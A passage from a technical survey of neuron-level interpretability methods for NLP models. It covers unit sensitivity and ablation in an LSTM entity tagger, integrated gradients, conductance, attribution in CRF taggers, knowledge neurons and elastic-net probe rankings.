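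B-LOC and I-ORG share unit 38, which ranks seventh for B-LOC and fourth for I-ORG. When Xin and colleagues ablated units in the B-LOC order, accuracy fell for both tags once they reached unit 38. When they reached it in the I-ORG order, B-LOC also lost accuracy, but less. They suggest that the unit matters less to B-LOC because it ranks lower for that tag.

They saw less of this spillover between B-PER and B-MISC, which they attribute to less overlap between the top units for those two tags. Their rankings do not really support this. B-PER and B-MISC share one unit in their top tens (unit 29), and so do B-LOC and I-ORG (unit 38). Among the 25 units ablated in each run, the first pair shares ten and the second shares eleven. Something other than the number of shared units must account for most of the difference in spillover.

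Overall accuracy stayed about the same throughout. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the tagger as a whole is robust, but the class sizes are a simpler explanation. Most words lie outside every entity, so a tagger that got every B-MISC tag wrong would lose at most a few points of overall accuracy.

The experiment also leaves open whether sensitivity is the best ranking. Since a score is the sum of its contributions, removing the largest contributors to B-LOC is bound to lower the B-LOC score on the words that had received that tag. The ablations do show that the loss is large enough to change the tags and that it carries over to new sentences. Showing that sensitivity improves on its two factors would require repeating the runs with units ordered by weight alone and by activation difference alone. The study doesn't include these runs, or one in random order, which would also be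 useful.

Ablating to zero does not exactly measure sensitivity either. Zeroing unit i subtracts W_ij h_i from the score of tag j, so on words tagged j it removes the unit's whole average contribution, whereas sensitivity is that contribution minus the average on other words. Replacing the activation with its mean on words not tagged j lowers the average score of tag j on its own words by exactly s_ij. The replacement value can matter a good deal in practice. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several in language and vision transformers, including zero, the mean and values resampled from other inputs. No single choice did the least damage in every setting, and resampling usually did the most.

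### Four training runs

To see which findings survive retraining, Xin and colleagues trained three more taggers that differed from the original only in their random seed. A seed determines the starting weights, so unit 10 in one tagger has no connection with unit 10 in another. They therefore compared relations between tags. For each tagger they took the sensitivities of the 50 units for one tag, correlated them with the sensitivities for another tag, and repeated this for all pairs. Four patterns appeared in every tagger:

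- The B and I tags of the same entity type generally correlate positively.
- I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC correlate positively with one another.
- The B tag of one type and the I tag of another generally correlate negatively, as with B-LOC and I-PER.
- O correlates negatively with all four I tags.

Unit 28 is an example of the second pattern, and unit 17, which has high values for B-LOC and I-MISC, is an exception to the third. The last pattern is clear in the six units with the highest sensitivity for O (19, 42, 32, 39, 23 and 27). Each also has a sensitivity of at least 0.59 for one B tag, but only unit 42 reaches 0.5 for any I tag.

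Xin and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the units may carry information about both the rough type of the current word and the position of entity boundaries. A word that follows an O can be tagged O or begin an entity, but it cannot continue one. A unit that marks "no entity is under way" would therefore support O and the B tags and work against the I tags. The tagger never receives its own previous tag as input, so this information would have to come from the preceding words. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has checked it by looking at what the units respond to. The caution about unit 17 also applies to the correlations. Two tags correlate positively if the same units have high sensitivities for both, even if those units take high values on one tag and low values on the other.

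The repeated runs cover only the correlations. The ablations cover four of the nine tags in a single network, which is small and not very accurate. Xin and colleagues adapted it from *NCRF++* (Yang and Zhang, 2018), a toolkit whose best entity tagger scores an F1 of 91.35, against 86.4 for the 50-unit model. That tagger reads in both directions, also processes the characters of each word, and ends in a CRF, so a word's tag no longer depends only on that word's scores. The contributions to those scores are still exact, but they explain less of the choice of tag. It is an open question whether units would specialise to the same degree in such a tagger, and Xin and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

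### Adding the same number to every weight

Sensitivity has a flaw that follows from the softmax. Suppose someone adds a number c to unit i's output weights for all nine tags. On every word, all nine scores then change by c × h_i. Since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, every probability and every predicted tag stays the same. The sensitivities do change:

new s_ij = s_ij + c × (difference in mean activation for tag j)

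Two taggers that behave identically on every sentence can therefore have different sensitivities and rankings. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, identify the same problem for attribution in general. A unit with equal weights for all classes has no effect on a softmax output, but its contribution to each score may be large.

Their repair is to centre the weights, which means subtracting the unit's mean weight across all tags:

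centred W_ij = W_ij − (W_i1 + W_i2 + … + W_i9) / 9

Centring the weights leaves the tagger's output unchanged and gives a weight of zero to any unit whose weight is the same for every tag. One can also centre the scores, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) does, so that a shift common to all of them does not count as an effect.

The alternative is to compare two tags directly. A unit contributes (W_i,B-LOC − W_i,B-ORG) × h_i to the difference between the B-LOC and B-ORG scores, so any constant added to both weights cancels out. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make this kind of comparison with images of handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they erase the pixels whose importance for 8 most exceeds their importance for 3.

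The table below shows all three measures for three invented units. The last three columns give each unit's difference in mean activation for B-LOC multiplied by the raw weight, by the centred weight, and by the gap between the B-LOC and B-ORG weights.

| Unit | Mean difference | Weight, B-LOC | Weight, B-ORG | Weight, other seven tags | Sensitivity for B-LOC | With centred weights | B-LOC against B-ORG |
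|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0 |

Unit Q has the highest sensitivity for B-LOC but no influence on any tag, and centring removes it from the ranking. Centring does not separate units P and R very clearly. Unit P favours only B-LOC, while unit R favours B-LOC and B-ORG equally and so cannot help the tagger choose between them. Comparing the two tags directly shows this difference. Such a comparison is useful for explaining, for example, why the tagger called "Baghdad" a place and not an organisation, while centred weights suit a general ranking for one tag.

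The flaw's effect on the published table depends on how the tagger was trained. For one word, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to W_ij is (p_j − y_j) h_i, where p_j is the predicted probability of tag j, and y_j is 1 for the correct tag and 0 for the others. The p's and the y's each sum to 1, so the gradients for a unit's nine weights sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the unit's mean weight at its random starting value, which is normally small. Yang and Zhang train with plain stochastic gradient descent, and Xin and colleagues mostly kept the toolkit's settings, so their sensitivities are probably close to the centred ones. Optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately and can change the mean, so centring is safer for other taggers.

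Centring assumes that adding the same amount to every score has no effect, which is false for units that feed into a normalisation step before the output layer. Many transformers have such a step, which divides the hidden vector by the standard deviation of its entries. A unit that adds a large vector increases that standard deviation, which shrinks all the scores and flattens the probabilities, even if the added vector itself changes every score by about the same amount.

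Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found feed-forward neurons that work in this way in the last layer of GPT-2 and several other language models. They fixed a neuron's activation at its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its divisor constant. In GPT-2 Small, the two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six of the neurons that work in this way the second was much smaller, sometimes a small fraction of the first. These neurons change the model's confidence but rarely change which word it ranks first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also supports this explanation, since ablating such neurons in versions of GPT-2 without the normalisation left the loss almost unchanged.

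The 50-unit tagger has no normalisation step, so adding the same amount to every tag's score doesn't change the tag probabilities. In a transformer tagger, a neuron whose direct contribution to every tag is close to zero could still change all the tag probabilities through normalisation.

### Pushing towards a tag and detecting something

A high sensitivity for B-LOC means that a unit pushes the tagger towards B-LOC on the words that get that tag, but it does not show what the unit detects. The unit might respond to place names, to the word "in" just before them, or to the datelines that open news reports. Xin and colleagues say they can only speculate about what information their units carry, and Sajjad and colleagues make the same point about attribution methods in general.

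Units with similar output weights can behave differently, as Lakretz and colleagues found in a language model. They gave it sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", in which the verb must agree with "boys" and not with the closer noun "car". Two units, 776 and 988, keep the subject's number until the verb arrives. Ten others have much the same pattern of output weights, with singular and plural verbs clearly separated, but they follow the number of the most recent noun, so after "car" they favour the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues distinguished the two groups by ablating each unit in turn and following the activations through the sentence.

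In larger models, the units that detect something and the units that produce it can be almost entirely different. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined features that sparse autoencoders extracted from Gemma 2, a Google language model. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a longer list of mostly zero values. A feature's input score measures how far the words that activate it match the words its weights promote. Its output score measures how strongly the model favours those promoted words when researchers amplify the feature. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Another, in layer 22, promoted the word "hair" with an output score of 0.81 but had an input score of 0. Few features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high mainly in the first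 half of the network, and output scores mainly in the last third.

These are features of a language model, not units of a tagger, and a one-layer tagger cannot have such a division between layers. Even so, the result is a reason not to call a unit "the place-name unit" only because it has a high sensitivity for B-LOC. Activation statistics should also support the name, and the words that activate the unit should include those on which it contributes most.

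### Units with sensitivities near zero

Unit 7 has no sensitivity above 0.10 for any tag. Xin and colleagues propose, as future work, removing such units to see the effect and perhaps shrink the network. The test is worth doing because a unit with sensitivities near zero can still be very important.

A unit whose activation is nearly constant can still contribute to the score for each tag. Suppose a unit stays close to 0.9 on every word and has weights of 2 for O and −1 for the other tags. The difference in mean activation and the sensitivity are both almost zero for every tag, but on each word the unit adds about 1.8 to the score for O and subtracts about 0.9 from the others. The output layer in Xin and colleagues' formula has no constant term, so a unit like this could supply one. Setting it to zero might change many tags, while setting it to its mean would change almost none.

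Averaging can also hide a unit that raises a tag's score on some words and lowers it on others. If a unit adds 1 to the B-LOC score on country names and subtracts 1 on an equal number of city names, its mean contribution on words tagged B-LOC is zero. If its contribution elsewhere is about zero, its sensitivity for B-LOC is also about zero, although it affects all of those names. The distribution of contributions, or their mean absolute value, would reveal the effect.

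A unit can also affect the tags through other units. In an LSTM, the activations at one word help set the gates at the next, and the direct contribution omits this effect. Lakretz and colleagues describe one such unit, number 1150. Its output weights do not separate singular from plural verbs, so its direct contribution hardly favours either form. Its cell value rises between the subject and the verb and drops immediately afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of the two units that store the subject's number lie 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of the other weights into those gates, and its weights to their input gates lie 16.2 and 7.2 below. An open forget gate keeps the stored value and a closed input gate blocks input from new nouns, so the two units retain the subject's number while unit 1150 is active.

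This account rests mostly on the connections. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated the 1,300 units one at a time, only units 776 and 988 had an unusually large effect. Zeroing unit 776 cut verb-form accuracy from 92% to 48% on sentences like the one about the boys. Unit 1150 had no such effect alone, but ablating it together with the other units that track sentence structure lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than ablating random groups of the same size did.

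The 50-unit tagger could have such a unit, since its activations feed its gates in the same way. The published ablations may not detect one, because Xin and colleagues do not specify whether the zeroed activation also enters the gates at the next word. If it reaches only the output layer, the ablation measures the direct contribution again. If it also reaches the gates, part of the damage comes from changes in the other 49 units, and the sensitivities do not include those changes.

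## Attributing tags to units through several layers

In the 50-unit tagger, a unit's direct contribution to a tag is exact because the tag's score is a weighted sum of the activations. A unit in the lower layer of a two-layer LSTM, or below the top layer of a transformer, has no output weight. It affects the score through other units, gates, nonlinear functions and normalisation, so its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Attribution methods for such units use gradients in place of output weights.

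### Activation times gradient

The gradient of a tag score with respect to a unit is the rate at which the score changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. The simplest credit for unit i multiplies the two:

credit_i = a_i × ∂S/∂a_i

To compute a unit's credit, a researcher runs the tagger on a sentence, picks one number S to explain, such as the B-LOC score at "Baghdad", and backpropagates from S through the network. One backward pass gives the gradient of S with respect to every unit at every word. In the last layer the gradient is the output weight W_ij, so the credit equals the direct contribution. In lower layers a unit has a separate credit for each word, since its activation at "for" can affect the tag of "Baghdad".

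*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the product of a unit's activation a_i and the slope of the score as an approximation to the effect of ablating the unit. If the slope stayed constant between 0 and a_i, setting the unit to zero would lower the score by exactly this product. Measuring that drop directly takes one run per unit, and large language models have millions of units.

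### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope often varies with the activation. Suppose a unit has activation 2 at "Baghdad" and affects the B-LOC score through S = 3 × min(a, 1). The score is 3, and zeroing the unit would lower it to 0. But the curve is flat above a = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the unit is assigned no attribution. An LSTM's gates and tanh function also flatten out at their extremes.

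Multiplying the gradient by the activation can also give a unit too much credit. If S = max(0, a − 1) and a = 1.1, the score is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the unit gets a credit of 1.1, eleven times the whole score. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn about this overshoot.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid both errors by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, which should carry no information, to the real input x:

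IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the first example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1.5, so the credit is 1.5 × 2 = 3, the full score.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points. If the slope at the kink is treated as zero, the example gives 2.7 with 20 evenly spaced points and 2.94 with 100. The error is easy to detect because the exact credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total of the approximate credits within 5% of this difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system.

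### Conductance

Integrated gradients, as first defined, credits the input, which for a tagger means the word vectors. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden units. By the chain rule, an input affects the output through each of the units in a layer, and the conductance of unit y is the part of the credit that passes through y:

Cond_y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_i) dα

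The conductances of all the units in a layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a much simpler calculation gives the same result:

Cond_y ≈ Σ_k (∂F/∂y at step k) × (y_k − y_{k−1})

The researcher moves the word vectors from the baseline to their real values in small steps. At each step, the researcher multiplies the gradient with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation.

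*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to hidden units, but notes that recent benchmarks use other versions. One of them moves the hidden activations along a straight line instead of the input. The choice can change how much credit each unit gets. For example, suppose two units have activations A = 2 and B = 1, and the score is min(A + B, 1). As the word vector moves from the baseline to its real value, A rises steadily from 0 to 2, while B stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1. Conductance gives A all the credit because the score reaches its maximum before B starts to rise, while moving both activations in a straight line from 0 gives A two thirds of the credit and B one third.

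| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, whole layer scaled from zero | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Drop in score when one unit is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conductance assigns all the attribution to A because A raises the score to its maximum before B becomes active. Zeroing either unit alone doesn't change the score, since the other is enough to maintain it, but zeroing both lowers it by 1. The four rows measure slightly different things, and a paper that reports "integrated gradients for neurons" should specify which path it used.

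### How well the credits predict ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures of importance in an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters (groups of units) with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and correlated the drop in score with each measure. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They point out that ablating a single filter is close to taking a gradient, which favours activation times gradient. Conductance did better when they trained new classifiers on only the five filters ranked highest by each measure. Accuracy over four tasks averaged 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for activation times gradient and 46.5% for activation.

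Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of units in a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of units in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values, and checked whether the summed credits matched the change in score. In the second layer, the plain gradient times the change in activation had a mean error of 255.3, against 255.5 for their version of conductance, and ran about 40 times faster. They caution that saturation could make the plain gradient much worse in other networks. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline instead of gradients, had an error of 145.7.

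*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring feed-forward neurons on a million prompts. Each method selected five neurons per layer, and causal tests checked whether the resulting groups were sufficient and necessary for the model's predictions. Coverage was 9.04% for standardised activation times gradient, 6.31% for the gradient alone, and between 2.53% and 2.74% for the three scores based only on activations. Randomly shuffled groups did slightly better than those three. These results strongly support using gradients, although even the best method had low coverage.

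The choice of gradient-based method seems to matter less for the highest-ranked units. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared integrated gradients over eight steps with RelP, a method that modifies the rules of backpropagation and needs less computation. In the language model Pythia-1B, the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

### The baseline

Integrated gradients divides the difference in a tag's score between an input and a baseline among the units, so the credits depend on the baseline. In the last layer the slope is constant, so the credit of unit i for tag j is W_ij × (h_i − b_i), where b_i is the unit's baseline value. A baseline of zero gives the direct contribution. If the baseline is the unit's mean on words not tagged j, the average credit over words tagged j equals the sensitivity.

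A nearly constant unit that supports O, like the one in the previous section, therefore gets large credit with a zero baseline and almost none with a mean baseline. Credit from the zero baseline shows what the unit adds to the score, while credit from the mean baseline shows whether it helps distinguish this word from others.

For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero word vectors as the baseline. They acknowledge that no real word has such a vector, but argue that this baseline works because training leaves unimportant words with small vectors. Another option is the activation on a contrasting sentence, for example one where a person's name replaces "Baghdad". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the zero and contrasting-sentence baselines gave the same ranking of the top 50 neurons and shared 944 of the top 1,024. This agreement is reassuring,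 but it comes from one task in one family of models.

### Taggers with a CRF

A CRF tagger chooses a whole sequence of tags, so the attribution has to start from the score of a sequence. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016) uses the standard form:

score(y) = Σ_t P_{t, y_t} + Σ_t A_{y_t, y_{t+1}}

p(y | x) = exp(score(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(score(y′))

Here P_{t,k} is the output layer's score for tag k at word t, and A contains the learned transition scores. Units affect P but not A, which Huang and colleagues note is the same at every position in the sentence.

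*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives the gradient from which backpropagation starts:

∂ log p(y | x) / ∂P_{t,k} = 1[y_t = k] − p(y_t = k | x)

The first term is 1 if the sequence has tag k at word t and 0 otherwise. The second is the marginal probability of the tag, which adds up the probabilities of all sequences that have tag k at that word. For a unit in the last layer, activation times gradient then becomes

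credit_i = h_i × (W_{i, y_t} − Σ_k p(y_t = k | x) W_ik)

The gradient of the chosen tag's log-probability with respect to a final-layer unit is the unit's weight for that tag minus its average weight over all tags, with likely tags counting for more. Adding the same number to all of the unit's weights doesn't change its credit, so using the log-probability avoids the flaw that affects raw contributions. But the credit also saturates, because if the tagger is 99.9% sure of the tag, the two terms are nearly equal and every unit's credit is close to zero.

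The transition scores cause another difficulty, because they can decide a tag by themselves. Suppose that only three sequences are possible for the name "Rolf Ekeus":

| Tags | Word-tag scores | Transition score | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER, I-PER | 4 + 1 | 2 | 7 | 84% |
| B-PER, B-LOC | 4 + 2 | −1 | 5 | 11% |
| B-PER, O | 4 + 0 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

The units at "Ekeus" give B-LOC a score of 2 and I-PER a score of 1. The tagger still outputs I-PER, because I-PER is likely to follow B-PER and B-LOC is not. The sequence B-PER I-PER scores 2 points higher than B-PER B-LOC. The units contribute −1 to this difference and the transitions contribute +3.

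A list of the units with the highest credit for I-PER would be a misleading explanation of this tag, because without the transition scores the model would have tagged the word as a place. Integrated gradients also leaves out the transitions' contribution. If it starts from a layer of zeros, the credits for the difference in score between the two sequences add up to −1, and the transitions' 3 points stay in the baseline. An explanation of a CRF tagger should therefore report the transition scores alongside the units' credits and compare the chosen sequence with its closest rival.

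### Credit for input features

Much of the work on explaining entity taggers attributes tags to the input instead of to hidden units. *EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) studied LSTM-CRF taggers for Turkish and Finnish. These taggers receive the possible grammatical analyses of each word, with features such as case and number. For example, the Finnish word "Kiinassa" ("in China") has a case ending that means "in".

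The method removes one grammatical feature at a time from all the words of an entity and records how the probability of each entity type changes. Ridge regression (linear regression that keeps its weights small) then turns these changes into one importance value per feature. The method computes the probability from the word-tag scores over the entity, without a transition term, so it cannot detect a case like "Rolf Ekeus".

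For Finnish locations, five of the seven most important features were cases, including those for "in", "into" and "out of". Güngör and colleagues also compared the important features for five entity types with the hand-written rules of an older tagger. Of the 40 features their method ranked as important, 18 appeared in the rules, including all seven for locations but only one of eight for times. The comparison is loose, because a neural tagger may use different clues from those that linguists wrote down.

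These importance values are easy to interpret because each feature's meaning is known before the analysis starts, but they do not locate anything inside the network. Attribution to hidden units identifies specific units but does not explain what they represent.

### Knowledge neurons

Each credit so far explains one prediction in one sentence. A unit's general role requires combining credits over many sentences, and the best-known attempt is Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They looked for feed-forward neurons in BERT that express a fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Their procedure had three steps:

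1. They wrote the fact as several fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. For each prompt they computed integrated gradients of the correct answer's probability, raising activations from 0 in 20 steps, and kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest credit.
3. They kept only neurons shared by most of the prompts, and adjusted the cut-off until the average was two to five neurons per fact.

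The formula in the paper scales one neuron at a time, but the code presumably scales a whole layer at once. BERT has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so scaling each one separately would take more than six million gradient calculations for a fact with nine prompts, and the reported time for such a fact is 13.3 seconds. If the code did follow the formula, the fundamental theorem of calculus implies that a neuron's credit would equal the exact drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero, and the gradients would be a roundabout way of doing ablation.

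The procedure found 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Either intervention changed the probability by less than 2% when the same procedure selected neurons by activation alone. Activation is a weak baseline, however, since it predicted the effects of ablation poorly in the image classifier. Two other results are more informative. Facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, and the neurons were more active on web text that mentioned both parts of a fact (mean activation 0.485) than on text that mentioned only the first (0.019).

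*Darkness Visible* (2026) disputes that such neurons store facts. It applied the method to 20 prompts in one layer of a language model and took the 20 neurons with the highest credit for each. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, although the prompts asked for unrelated answers such as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper argues that these neurons push the model towards function words, so they strongly influence every prediction without storing any particular fact.

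The replication used the full gradient calculation, but its top-20 lists from single prompts are cruder than the small sets of neurons that Dai and colleagues kept after comparing prompts. It shows that a high attribution score alone cannot distinguish a neuron that detects something specific from one that affects nearly every output, but it does not show that Dai and colleagues' neurons behave the same way. The same caution applies to a tagger unit that only separates O from all the entity tags.

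### Testing the top units with controls

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, used the same version of integrated gradients to test whether ablation can remove gender stereotypes from a language model. They used prompts that ask for the gender of, for example, a "nurturing person" to select feed-forward neurons. They then ablated the top neurons and tested the model on new prompts, some about stereotypes and some about words with a factual gender, such as "sister". The table gives the expected answer's share of the probability among three candidates for Llama-3.1-8B.

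| Ablation | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Top 50 neurons set to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Top 50 neurons set to their mean | 61.5% | 88.2% |
| 50 random neurons set to zero | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 50 stereotype-only neurons set to zero | 68.0% | 91.8% |

The random control shows that integrated gradients picked neurons that matter to the model's output. On the stereotype prompts, replacing their activations with the mean had less than a third of the effect of setting them to zero. Much of the effect of zeroing therefore comes from giving the neurons an unusual value.

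The neurons were not specific to stereotypes. Zeroing them also damaged factual answers. In a second model, Olmo-7B, setting the top 50 to their mean lowered the score by 32.5 points on factual prompts but only 13.9 on stereotypes. The last row of the table covers neurons that the method identified for stereotype prompts but no other type of gender question. Ablating them changed none of the model's preferred answers.

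Zeroing the top 50 neurons shifted probability on stereotype prompts to neutral answers such as "person", whose share rose from 3.4% to 29.2%, while the share of the opposite gender fell. On StereoSet, an older test of stereotypes, the change was not statistically significant. In Olmo, zeroing five neurons credited with pronoun prediction cut the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words from 308 to 130 over the test prompts, and verbs replaced many of them. A test limited to stereotyped answers would have counted part of this grammatical damage as a reduction in bias.

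## Ranking units by the weights of a linear probe

Attribution starts from a tag score, which translation models and language models don't produce. Dalvi and colleagues instead train linear probes on these models and use a probe's weights to measure how important each unit is for each tag. They call the method Linguistic Correlation Analysis.

### From activations to a ranking

The method has four steps:

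1. Record the frozen model's activations on tagged sentences. In the translation models, the encoder is a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 2,000 units.
2. Train a probe with one weight per unit and tag.
3. For each tag, sort the units by the absolute value of their weights, so that a strongly negative weight counts as much as a strongly positive one.
4. Merge the lists for the separate tags into one ranking for the whole tag set.

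In step 2, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ_i log P_θ(l_i | x_i) + λ_1 Σ|θ| + λ_2 Σθ²

where θ contains all the weights and P_θ(l_i | x_i) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag of word i. The first term falls as the probe becomes more accurate. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of the weights, and the third, the L2 penalty, grows with their squares. λ_1 and λ_2 set the strength of the penalties. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net.

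The merge in step 4 uses a threshold that rises from near zero to 100%. At each threshold, the algorithm takes the fewest top units that hold that share of a tag's total absolute weight, does the same for every tag, and appends any new units to the ranking. Here is an invented example with four units and two tags:

| Unit | Weight for noun | Weight for verb |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 2 |
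| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 7 |

The absolute weights for each tag add up to 10. At a threshold of 50%, unit A is enough for nouns and unit D for verbs, so these two rank first. At 80%, both tags also need unit B, so it ranks next, and unit C ranks last.

The top unit for every tag enters the ranking at the first threshold, however rare the tag. The best unit for interjections therefore ranks alongside the best unit for nouns, although it affects far fewer words. With 1,272 supertags, this threshold can add hundreds of units. The merged ranking is a fair summary of all the tags, but it does not order units by their effect on overall accuracy.

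### What the penalties do to correlated units

Suppose units A and B carry the same information, but A's activations are 10% larger, and the probe needs 1.1 × (weight of A) + (weight of B) to equal 2. The L1 penalty is lowest when A's weight is 1.82 and B's is zero, while the L2 penalty is lowest when the weights are about 1.00 and 0.90. With L1 alone, B therefore ranks at the bottom even though it is almost interchangeable with A.

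The L2 penalty spreads weight across interchangeable units, which can also make the ranking misleading. If ten such units share a total weight of 2, each gets 0.2. A single unit with a weight of 0.5 then ranks above each of them, although the group contributes four times as much.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties. They found that strongly correlated inputs then tend to enter or leave the model together, while the L1 term still sets many weights to zero. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected some properties to depend on single units and others on groups. According to the survey by Sajjad and colleagues, other researchers have used L1 alone to find a few specialised units, or L2 alone to find groups.

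The strength of the penalties matters too. On English part-of-speech tagging, the probe's accuracy was 94.01% without penalties, 82.80% with an L1 strength of 0.001, and 93.71% with an L2 strength of 0.001. Dalvi and colleagues chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.40%. Many other settings came within a percentage point of that, so accuracy is a weak guide to which ranking to trust.

A unit's output weights in a tagger can all shift by the same number without changing the loss, but the same shift in its probe weights changes the penalty. The L2 penalty is lowest when a unit's weights average zero, and the L1 penalty when their median is zero. Training the probe therefore does much of the centring that sensitivity lacks.

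### Tagging results on translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues tested the rankings in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained probe unchanged and set all activations to zero except those of the top or bottom 10%, 15% or 20% of units. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on only the selected units. The table shows accuracy for English part-of-speech tags in the translation model.

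| Units kept | Masking, top | Masking, bottom | Retraining, top | Retraining, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

With all units, the probe scored 93.5%. The top units beat the bottom units by a wide margin in the masking test and by a much smaller one after retraining. So the ranking reflects what the original probe relied on, but the low-ranked units also carry a lot of information about the tags.

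None of these subsets matches the most-frequent-tag rule, which scores 91.6%. For French morphological tags, the translation model's probe scored 88.0%, below the rule's 89.5%. Results like these cannot show that the units encode grammar beyond what can be predicted from the word alone.

The semantic tags, which mark meanings such as person, location or event, are better evidence. The rule scored 84.2% on them, against 90.1% for the full probe. A probe retrained on the top 10% of units scored 85.6%, and one retrained on the bottom 10% scored 73.4%.

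Averaged over four tasks, retraining on the top 10% of units beat retraining on the bottom 10% by 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 points in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more widely, but add that the difference could come from the architecture, since the language models process text in only one direction.

### Tags that need a few units and tags that need dozens

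To measure how focused a tag is, Dalvi and colleagues counted the top units that together account for 25% of its total absolute weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen units. End-of-sentence markers, question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions needed fewer than ten, and months of the year only a couple. Location names were among the most distributed semantic tags.

Closed classes, such as determiners and months, have a small, fixed membership, while open classes, such as nouns and verbs, keep gaining new words. The contrast also appears in transformers, where Durrani and colleagues found that interjections and the word "to" needed few units in all the models they studied, while plural proper nouns needed many.

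Closed classes most likely need fewer units than nouns because a probe can identify them by recognising a handful of words, whereas nouns vary much more in meaning and context. Tag frequency may also play a part. The first term of the loss adds up over words, so a rare tag contributes little to it, and the L1 penalty leaves that tag with few non-zero weights. This could explain the result for interjections, which are rare in newspaper text, but not for determiners, which are very common. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2022) found that determiners needed as few as ten units.

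Some units also serve several tags. Dalvi and colleagues found units common to all forms of adjective and others specific to comparative or superlative adjectives. In French, several units that separated singular from plural future verbs in the detailed morphological task corresponded to a single future-tense unit in the part-of-speech task. They conclude that the model arranges linguistic properties in a hierarchy. But the tag sets are also hierarchical, so part of this pattern may come from the probes' labels.

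### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb". Such a probe would score well on part-of-speech tagging even if the activations contained no information about the word's role in the sentence.

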